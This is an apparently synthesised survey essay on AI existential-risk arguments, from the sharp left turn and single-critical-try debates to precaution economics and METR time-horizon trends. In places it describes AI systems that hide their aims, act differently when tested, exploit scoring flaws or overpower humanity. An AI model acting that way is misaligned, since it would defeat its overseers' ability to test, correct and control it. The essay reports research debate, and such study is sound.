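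*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the opposite view, which Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope defend. They think alignment should generalise further than capability, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do, and ask a person when it was unsure. This is a good answer if the AI is motivated to respect those preferences. Soares doubts that training produces a motive that survives new knowledge and options.

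Critics also dispute the analogy. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that evolution did fairly well, since humans are not extinct and most people still want children. Pope attributes humanity's sudden rise to people passing on ideas far faster than other animals can. Language models already learn from the results, so he expects no second jump of that kind. Byrnes replies that for knowledge to grow, people must also pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. He argues that once AI systems can do this on their own in any field, they will keep creating situations their designers never considered.

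Byrnes prefers a different analogy, in which a demigod called Ev designed human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev gave them a sweet tooth and a taste for exploring, tested them in Africa, and left. She returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev would certainly be surprised, but whether she would be dismayed depends on what she wanted. She also didn't check on anyone while she was away, whereas AI developers can inspect and supervise a system while it runs. Byrnes accepts that this is an important difference but doubts that supervisors can keep up with an AI that is working out new things for itself. Byrnes expects the turn to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

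### One critical try

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. The book describes the central difficulty as crossing "the gap between before and after", meaning the transition from AI that couldn't overpower humanity if it went wrong to AI that could.

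Yudkowsky had already written of a "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He did not claim there that alignment was beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His worry was that people won't get the retries. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become able to overpower humanity if they try.
2. If they do it, nobody gets another chance.
3. Until then, people can only experiment on systems that can't do it, and a clever enough system will know which situation it is in.
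4. What people learn from those experiments won't be enough to make the later systems safe.

The first three premises could all be true and humanity could still succeed, so the last one carries the weight.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, supports this argument with cases from engineering and war. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, tested Mars Observer on the ground and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but it lost contact with the spacecraft eleven months after launch, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and slowly built up, then exploded when the engine restarted. With the Viking 1 lander, engineers could even correct mistakes after launch by sending new software by radio. But in November 1982 they sent an update for the battery that accidentally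 overwrote the software for pointing the antenna, and they never reached the lander again.

He also gives the everyday example of lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The test fails because the person can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

Paul Christiano had complained about this line of argument years earlier, in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Irretrievability*. He says Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The 2026 essay clearly doesn't make the second claim, since it says that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the earlier lessons. One of the essay's defenders compares the situation to an artist asking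 whether this month's paintings will cover the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

But the argument then depends on how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and another commenter points out that the essay gives no way to estimate this. Its examples show that careful people can fail on a first try, but not that they usually do. Byrnes notes in the same discussion that Germany also had only one try when it went around France's Maginot Line in 1940, and the plan worked. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the moon landing as an example of something complicated that people got right the first time, by practising in lower-stakes conditions that were close enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's example of the billion dollars is a reason to doubt that AI developers can do the same, because an AI, unlike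 lunar gravity, may behave differently during a rehearsal.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* jumps from current models to strong superintelligence and leaves out the most important period. In a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he divides the problem into steps. People first have to align or control an AI slightly below AGI, then work with that AI to do the same for AGI, and so on. At each step they have more help and a better idea of what the next system will be like. He does expect fast progress, though. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates.

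Steps help only if people notice what is going wrong and can correct it faster than it gets worse. A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes this point by treating Yudkowsky's cases as control problems. The trouble on Mars Observer built up over eleven months, but no sensor detected it. In MacAskill's sequence, the equivalent would be an early AI that hides its real aims and then helps to align its successor. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes safeguards that catch a misaligned model and let developers fix it, even if they can't get alignment right at the outset. This strategy fits MacAskill's picture and is sensible, but Viking 1 had a similar safeguard, which failed because the error affected the safeguard itself.

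Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, thinks the single-try argument assumes that today's AI is too unlike superintelligence for present work to matter. Its defenders say that present work is relevant but not enough. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it won't be enough, when it could include help from systems close to AGI and extra time gained by controlling them. One reader asked, conversely, how anyone could be confident that it will be enough. MacAskill's question seriously weakens the case for the book's near-certainty, but it weakens the case for concern in general much less. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he calls high.

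### A different kind of AI

Carlsmith wants to avoid a critical try by never letting any single AI system become powerful enough to wipe out humanity and seize control. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless because of the kind of AI he expects to matter. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he agrees with LeCun that language models won't grow into superintelligence and that some other design will. Unlike LeCun, who finds this reassuring, Byrnes finds it terrifying, and he has also argued that the drives LeCun proposes to build into such systems would make them callous and power-seeking.

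Byrnes argues that there must be some relatively simple way of learning that produces general intelligence. The instructions for building the human brain fit into a fairly small genome, and humans used the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes believes that language models don't have this way of learning, and expects that once somebody finds it, training will need very little computation, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. According to Byrnes, the AI 2027 scenario has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

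If this is right, superintelligence could appear in a world much like today's, before any company has released a weaker version for people to learn from. Governments that monitor large data centres might see nothing unusual. Tests could also miss a lot, because an AI that keeps learning can fail at a task during the test and learn to do it later.

This argument depends on there being only a short distance between "unimpressive" and "superintelligent". Otherwise, the new kind of AI could start out weak and improve over many years, and people would get used to it as they have to language models. Byrnes defends this claim by comparing the new AI to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but are then limited by what people already know. A system like AlphaZero has to learn from nothing, and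 most of the work is in reaching the level of a skilled human. Going far beyond that level takes little more. But chess has rules that settle who won, and it's less clear that an AI could go far beyond human level so easily in running a business, where results are slow and ambiguous.

There are other ways a new kind of system could arrive without a jump in capability. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that developers would mix the new method with imitation of human text, which would give them useful intermediate systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander expects companies to adopt a new method when language models stop improving, and progress to continue from there at the same rate.

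Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, though a few simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, have gone unnoticed for years. Byrnes relies more on the example of the brain. Researchers had spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how it learns and had not succeeded when Byrnes wrote, so a powerful method can stay undiscovered even when many people are looking for it.

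Byrnes challenges people who expect gradual change to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of one. This would be stronger evidence if anyone knew how the new AI will work, but Byrnes says nobody does. Byrnes also accepts that language models might reach superintelligence after all, and wants other people to prepare for that.

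### Are most surprises bad?

These arguments give some support to Langosco's claim that almost all technical surprises are bad, but the claim needs careful wording. If someone already puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, a surprise can raise it by at most one percentage point. The calculation instead requires that most surprises leave the outcome unchanged, as fixing one bug does when there is another behind it. Surprises can be mostly bad when someone expects things to go well, because they can disrupt whatever was keeping everyone safe.

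Langosco gives a good example of the second case. Nobody knows what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be able to do, so a safety plan that relies on specific assumptions about its abilities will probably fail. An ability that appeared without warning as models grew could ruin such a plan. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes a similar surprise from Castle Bravo, a US thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. But designers can also overestimate a bomb's yield, and a bomb that fell short of 6 megatons would have spread less fallout.

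Errors in predicting AI are mostly bad when safety depends on a narrow set of conditions. A random change to a wrong lock combination will almost never open the lock. If safe AI is similarly hard to reach by chance, a researcher who expects failure should still expect it after being wrong about the details. If AI would be safe under a wide range of conditions, many errors won't matter, and some will help.

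People disagree about which is the case. In the discussion under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, one participant compares alignment to car safety, which engineers gradually improve but never perfect. Another compares it to the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which either worked or didn't. The shuttle was lost because the seals got too cold to hold back hot gas. Soares's view suggests a narrow target, since an AI could have almost any goal and training doesn't strongly favour the right one. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticises one of the book's central arguments and asks only for enough control over AI systems' motives and options to use their labour safely. An AI with very strange tastes might meet that standard if it reliably refused to seize power.

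Language models often understand what people mean even when they put it badly, which is arguably one good technical surprise already. A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* points out that these models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, a far more detailed guide to human wishes than evolution gave humans about its "aims". Yudkowsky replies that any superintelligence would understand people, and that the danger lies in what it prefers. He is right that understanding isn't enough, but it does remove one way to fail and makes it harder to maintain that nearly every technical surprise is bad.

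The other good surprises on Langosco's list are more regulation, more concern among AI researchers, and enough delay for safety work to catch up. The 10% total is sensitive to small changes in the chance assigned to each route to safety. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one works, but at 3% each they give about 26%. Langosco says the size of the adjustment is debatable and small changes in such numbers may not be useful at all.

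It is also unclear whether all of these surprises would be good. Regulating large data centres won't do much if Byrnes is right and a single graphics card is enough. Langosco treats a ten-year delay as helpful, but MacAskill, who says he goes back and forth on this, leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now is better because it would spread out the later burst of AI-driven research and give society an earlier warning. Some precautions may also fail by default while others succeed. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Langosco's post, expects formal global regulation to fail by default but thinks an informal moral stigma against AI would probably succeed.

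## How uncertainty changes a probability and a decision

Cowen treats an unpredictable future as a reason to play down any particular catastrophe, while Langosco finds it worrying. A simple calculation shows how both can be right about different cases. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 10 further doublings of capability, and a forecaster uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, to describe how many doublings will occur over some period. The curve has its centre at the number the forecaster expects, μ. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how far off that number could easily be. The chance of reaching the danger point is

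P = 1 − Φ((10 − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance of a result below the point z standard deviations above the centre. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Doublings expected | Chance of reaching 10 if σ = 2 | Chance of reaching 10 if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 23% |
| 11 | 69% | 60% |

Wider uncertainty raises the chance of an outcome beyond the central forecast and lowers the chance of one that the forecaster already expects. Suppose danger arrives after 10 doublings. If the forecaster expects 7, danger arrives only if the forecast is too low by at least 3. That is an error of 1.5 standard deviations when σ is 2 but only 0.75 when σ is 4, so doubling σ more than triples the risk. If the forecaster expects 11, the same increase in σ lowers the risk because progress becomes more likely to fall short of 10.

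As σ grows, one row rises toward 50% and the other falls toward it, but neither crosses it. Someone who goes from 7% to 90% must therefore have changed their central forecast, not just become less sure of it. In practice, the forecast and the uncertainty often change together. A forecaster who learns that past predictions of AI progress were usually too low should both widen the curve and move it up.

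The same reasoning applies to whether safety methods will work. Suppose they have to hold up for the same 10 doublings. A researcher who expects them to last for 12, with a σ of 2, gives them an 84% chance of lasting long enough, but only 69% if σ is 4. For a researcher who expects them to last for only 8, the same increase in σ raises the chance from 16% to 31%. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the first researcher more worried and the second less worried.

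Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to reach the danger point and the safety methods to fail by then. If these two events are independent, the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances.

| Forecast | Chance of catastrophe if both σ = 2 | Chance of catastrophe if both σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 doublings, methods last for 12 | 1% | 7% |
| 11 doublings, methods last for 12 | 11% | 18% |
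| 11 doublings, methods last for 8 | 58% | 41% |

The middle row describes someone who expects very powerful AI to be built and people to control it. More uncertainty lowers their estimate of the chance of powerful AI but raises their estimate of the overall risk, because it reduces their confidence in control even more.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution. More uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions, and a very good outcome can't make up for one that nobody survives. This is correct when ruin is an unlikely extreme, as it is for the forecaster who expects 7 doublings, but for someone who already expects ruin, more uncertainty lowers its probability.

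### When a small probability is enough

People can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, and a precaution that costs C lowers its probability by d. The precaution is worth taking if

d · L > C.

If the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, the precaution only has to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point to be worth its cost. A precaution that halves the risk would do this at every probability in the first table, so the decision would be the same at 7% as at 23%. But if nothing can reduce a risk, even a probability of 60% is no reason to spend money on it.

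The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument from unequal losses much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The paper is mainly about the climate, but it includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes. Weitzman starts from the fact that forecasters don't know σ either. Suppose someone expects 7 doublings and thinks σ is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The chance of at least 19 doublings is then about 0.07%, almost all of it from the possibility that σ is 4. A single bell curve with the same overall spread gives about 0.007%. Not knowing the spread fattens the tail, the far end of the distribution. More data helps less than one might hope, because extreme events hardly ever appear in it.

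Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines fat tails with the idea that losses hurt more and more as people approach having nothing. Worse disasters are less likely, but under his assumptions the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected harm has no upper limit. To get a finite answer, an economist has to put a limit on the worst case. Weitzman does this with a number λ for the value of survival, measured in multiples of what a person consumes. In one version of his model, the share of its consumption that society would give up to remove a probability q of total catastrophe is

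w = λq / (1 + λq).

Weitzman takes λ as 1,000 and q as 0.5%, and gets 83%. Estimates of the value of a single human life suggest a λ of roughly 100, which would give 33%. Nobody knows the right value of λ for a whole civilisation, and the result depends heavily on it. Weitzman accepts this and gives more modest practical advice, which is to study the worst cases and look for ways to reduce their probability quickly if it turns out to be too high.

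Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Those assumptions imply that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting, even one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies tolerate very small risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. The theorem also holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would make no difference to what anyone should do, however destructive they were.

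These objections show that a government can't use the theorem to decide how much to spend. In a later exchange that also included Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. One of those ideas that still holds is that an analyst who leaves out a catastrophe because its probability is small and hard to measure has in effect set the probability to zero without evidence.

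### Losses that nobody can recover from

Taleb and his co-authors reserve precaution for what they call ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. Ordinary dangers like crossing the road don't qualify, because one person's death doesn't spread to everyone else, and others may learn from it.

The better of the two reasons for treating ruin differently is that a small risk adds up when it is repeated. A gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable, but someone who takes it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of ruin, and after 10,000 times the chance is 63%. If every new generation of AI carried the same small risk, the total risk would grow in the same way. But if the risk started at one in 10,000 and halved with each generation because people learned from the last system, the total would never exceed two in 10,000.

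Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But refusing a technology may carry a risk of ruin too. If AI could prevent extinction from another cause, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses can't show which choice is better. Commenters on Gelman (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, similarly objected that benefits might also be enormous and that people tend to overlook the dangers of inaction. Taleb and colleagues compare taking a new global risk to solve an old problem to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. That is a fair reply when safer solutions exist, as they believe is the case with hunger.

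Taleb and colleagues' main example is genetically modified crops, which they want to restrict severely. In Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik finds the reasoning about ruin sensible but sees no evidence that the crops could cause it, only speculation and a handful of mostly suspect studies. Weitzman, whose own principle is close to theirs, isn't very worried about the crops either. He reasons that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so an artificial one is unlikely to take over. Taleb and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that natural changes happen slowly and locally, while an engineered crop can spread everywhere before anyone sees the effects. This is a disagreement about biology, and a precautionary principle can't resolve it. People who want to apply the principle to AI likewise have to argue that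 AI could cause ruin.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

Delay can be valuable if people learn something from it. Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Releasing it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 2,000 if it is not, so releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110. Never releasing it is worth zero. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe, and the delay reduces the value of a safe release to 80, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.

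Changing one number in the example can change the decision. If people could stop the disaster early, so that it cost only 100, releasing the system at once would be worth 90 − 10 = 80, which is better than waiting. If the tests missed half of all dangerous systems, releasing every system that passed would be worth 72 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −28. Never releasing the system would then be better, and the year of testing would have been useless.

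Some information comes only from using a technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model two ways of learning: learning by doing, which is risky because nobody can reverse the technology, and learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping later. They recommend that a regulator cap how much a technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways a company might learn, even if the company cares less about harm than society does. The proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be for AI. Looking back, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have done no significant harm.

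Waiting can also increase the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of using a model of a given ability, which builds up each month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it reduces the total only if safety research makes enough progress in that time. Without any progress, an extra month only adds exposure, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows in a similar model.

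Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan works through a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. The aim is to keep the risk to about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. This is impossible unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan's plan, which spends all of a company's computing power on safety before resuming development, requires somewhat higher productivity than that. At the lowest productivity at which the plan works, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

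The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the cost of delay in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a superintelligence might save. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with a fatal illness who is considering risky surgery. If people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, then launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

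(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. In Bostrom's fuller model, waits are longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting usually brings too little benefit.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these calculations leave out future generations, most of what living people want, and their consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper considers only people alive now, and his earlier work found that very long delays could be justified if future people count too. Readers can accept every probability in the model and still reject its conclusion because they disagree about whose interests matter.

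The harm from excessive caution is easy to miss because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that appealing to unequal losses can justify almost any amount of spending on safety. They prefer measures that are useful however soon AGI arrives, such as building up government expertise in testing AI systems. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt a policy review, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. But they note that AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

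### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In criminal trials and drug approval, the choice of who bears it is based on the harm a mistake could do, not on ignorance. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because people think jailing someone innocent is worse than freeing someone guilty. Drug regulators put it on the manufacturer because an unsafe drug can harm many patients before anyone notices.

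With AI, "nobody has proved it is dangerous" and "nobody has proved it is safe" can both be true. If ignorance alone justified going ahead, it would equally justify stopping. To choose between them, people have to compare the two possible mistakes. Let B be the cost of blocking a safe system, L the cost of allowing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Blocking it is better when

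p · L > (1 − p) · B, or p > B / (B + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed 50%. If allowing a dangerous system is 99 times worse, p only has to exceed 1%. Demanding proof of danger sets this threshold close to 100%, while demanding proof of safety sets it close to zero. Either demand may be reasonable for some values of B and L, but anyone who makes it has to defend those values and estimate p.

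Both demands for proof may also be impossible to meet. There might be no proof that AI can cause extinction until it does. And no number of harmless systems proves that the next one will be harmless, so strictly requiring proof of safety could amount to a permanent ban.

Even Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity only when there is reason to suspect global and irreversible harm. Ropeik objects that they never gave a good enough reason to suspect such harm from genetically modified crops. Weitzman puts the burden on economists who leave out the fat tail, and Nordhaus replies that Weitzman's assumptions are too strong to support so broad a claim.

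The burden of proof can also vary with the action. Taleb and colleagues would weigh costs and benefits as usual for small amounts of nuclear energy, where any harm would stay local, but want precaution for large amounts. With AI, people could ask for little evidence before a limited trial that they can stop, and for much more before a step they can't reverse, such as a company releasing an open model, because the company can't get the copies back.

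## The case for extending the trend lines

To judge how dangerous future AI systems might be, people need some idea of what those systems will be able to do, and many forecasters get it by extending the lines on existing graphs. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker writes that hardly anyone trusts such lines at first, including the people who now rely on them. They make their own guesses about how AI will develop, often without noticing, and eventually see that the lines were more accurate. Becker doesn't expect an essay to convince anyone of this, and offers his more as illustration than as evidence.

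This view is right if forecasters who extend a trend line do better, most of the time, than those who bend it on a hunch, even if the trend doesn't continue forever. The line is then the place to start, and anyone who departs from it should have a specific reason. Becker expects even writing quality and research taste, the knack of choosing experiments worth running, to double every three to seven months like other AI abilities. That expectation goes well beyond the data. METR has found similar growth rates in several fields, but there is no agreed scale for measuring a doubling in research taste.

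Many people who trust the trend lines are alarmed by them, because the lines soon reach abilities that could be dangerous. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation may put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. Mowshowitz would expect that to go badly and probably kill everyone. After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for superhuman AI researchers to 2027. Before that, even the most aggressive of them had given only a 50% chance of such systems before 2029. The lines only cover ability, so this alarm also depends on arguments about goals and control, like those of Soares and Yudkowsky.

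### Predicting large models from small ones

Extrapolation has worked best for prediction error, the quantity that scaling laws describe. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its error, usually called its loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as computation increased, with an exponent of about 0.05. Later that year, the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that the line held for another hundredfold increase in computation, with only small deviations.

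Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of size or data can remove, because some of what people write is impossible to predict.

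DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable error, the 0.251, comes from having too little data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same computation but has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The researchers built this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most of their tests.

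The small difference in loss means that Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token a probability of 14.4%, compared with 13.6% for Gopher. Yet Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on a broad exam of school and professional subjects, a gain whose size the formula does not predict.

Chinchilla also corrected a mistake about how to build models. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded from the earlier scaling laws that developers should spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as the model. Even so, the line for loss had held up well.

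OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a stricter test, because the researchers made their forecast in advance. They fitted a curve relating loss (L) to computation (C), of the form L = a · C^(−b) + c, to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss accurately. They also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's success on a selection of programming problems, and did well.

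This is an impressive record, but scaling laws don't predict when a given loss will be reached. In November 2026, METR reported that the loss of OpenAI's models had recently begun to fall faster. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that this happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years and then caught up from around March. If so, loss could have followed a smooth scaling law throughout and still bent suddenly when plotted against time.

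### What METR's line measures

Time horizons are closer to what people want to know, since they measure which tasks a model can do. A program can score the result of each METR task. The contractors who attempt the tasks have about five years' experience, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers correct the score of any run in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

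The curve from the first section can also be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% chance of success on two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. It expects the same at higher levels of reliability, but has too few short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

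The contractors come to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 post that introduced the measure, argues that errors in the horizons have little effect on forecast dates. If every horizon were ten times too long, reaching a given level would take about 3.3 (log₂ 10) more doublings. That would delay the forecast date by about two years if the doubling time is seven months, or about one year if it is 3.6 months.

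This works only if the error is the same size for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that it may not be, because METR might have given the harder tasks to stronger contractors. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others, and the doubling time would be wrong. Nobody outside METR can check whether this happened.

Equal steps on the graph may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models moved through that easier range between GPT-4, in 2023, and early 2025. If horizons have kept doubling as fast since then, even though the doublings have become harder, recent progress may be more impressive than it looks on the graph.

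Straight-line growth also appears in a measure that doesn't use human working time at all. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are useful only briefly, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

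score = σ(α · (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. A model that has taken both an easy test and a hard one links the two, and with enough links a computer can estimate every C and D together. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

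Ho and colleagues didn't put dates or computation into the formula, but the estimated capability of the best models still rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At this rate, time horizons would double every four or five months.

This is fairly good evidence that METR's straight line isn't just an artifact of METR's tasks. But the ECI combines all of a model's abilities into one number, and the straightness of its trend depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. People also tend to notice straight graphs more. A commenter under *Straight lines on graphs* recalls Gordon Moore remarking that people used "Moore's law" for almost anything about semiconductors that looks straight on logarithmic paper.

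### A shrinking doubling time

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January 2026, METR published a revision with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time now depended heavily on which models the researchers included. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks in late 2025, and the last column of the table projects that horizon one year ahead at each revised doubling time.

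| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

The revised tasks made recent progress look faster partly by changing the scores of models that hadn't changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The 131-day figure has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which overlaps with the interval of 129 to 211 days for the older figure of 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Contractors had timed only five of the 31 long tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates.

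By then the test was running short of tasks hard enough for the models. METR can find the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50% only if the model fails enough tasks. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks to the task set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times for the new set are estimates, and Newsroom America notes that models remain weaker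 on tasks that require judgement.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had already used that rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

It also allows a rough check on the forecasts in the table. A working week is about 40 hours. The line through all models since 2019 gave half of that, the line since 2023 came very close, and the line since 2024 gave more than twice as much. The comparison is loose, because it starts from a single model and the tasks changed in between. But the three forecasts, all made by extending a straight line, differ by a factor of almost five after only one year, so the forecast depends heavily on the line's starting year.

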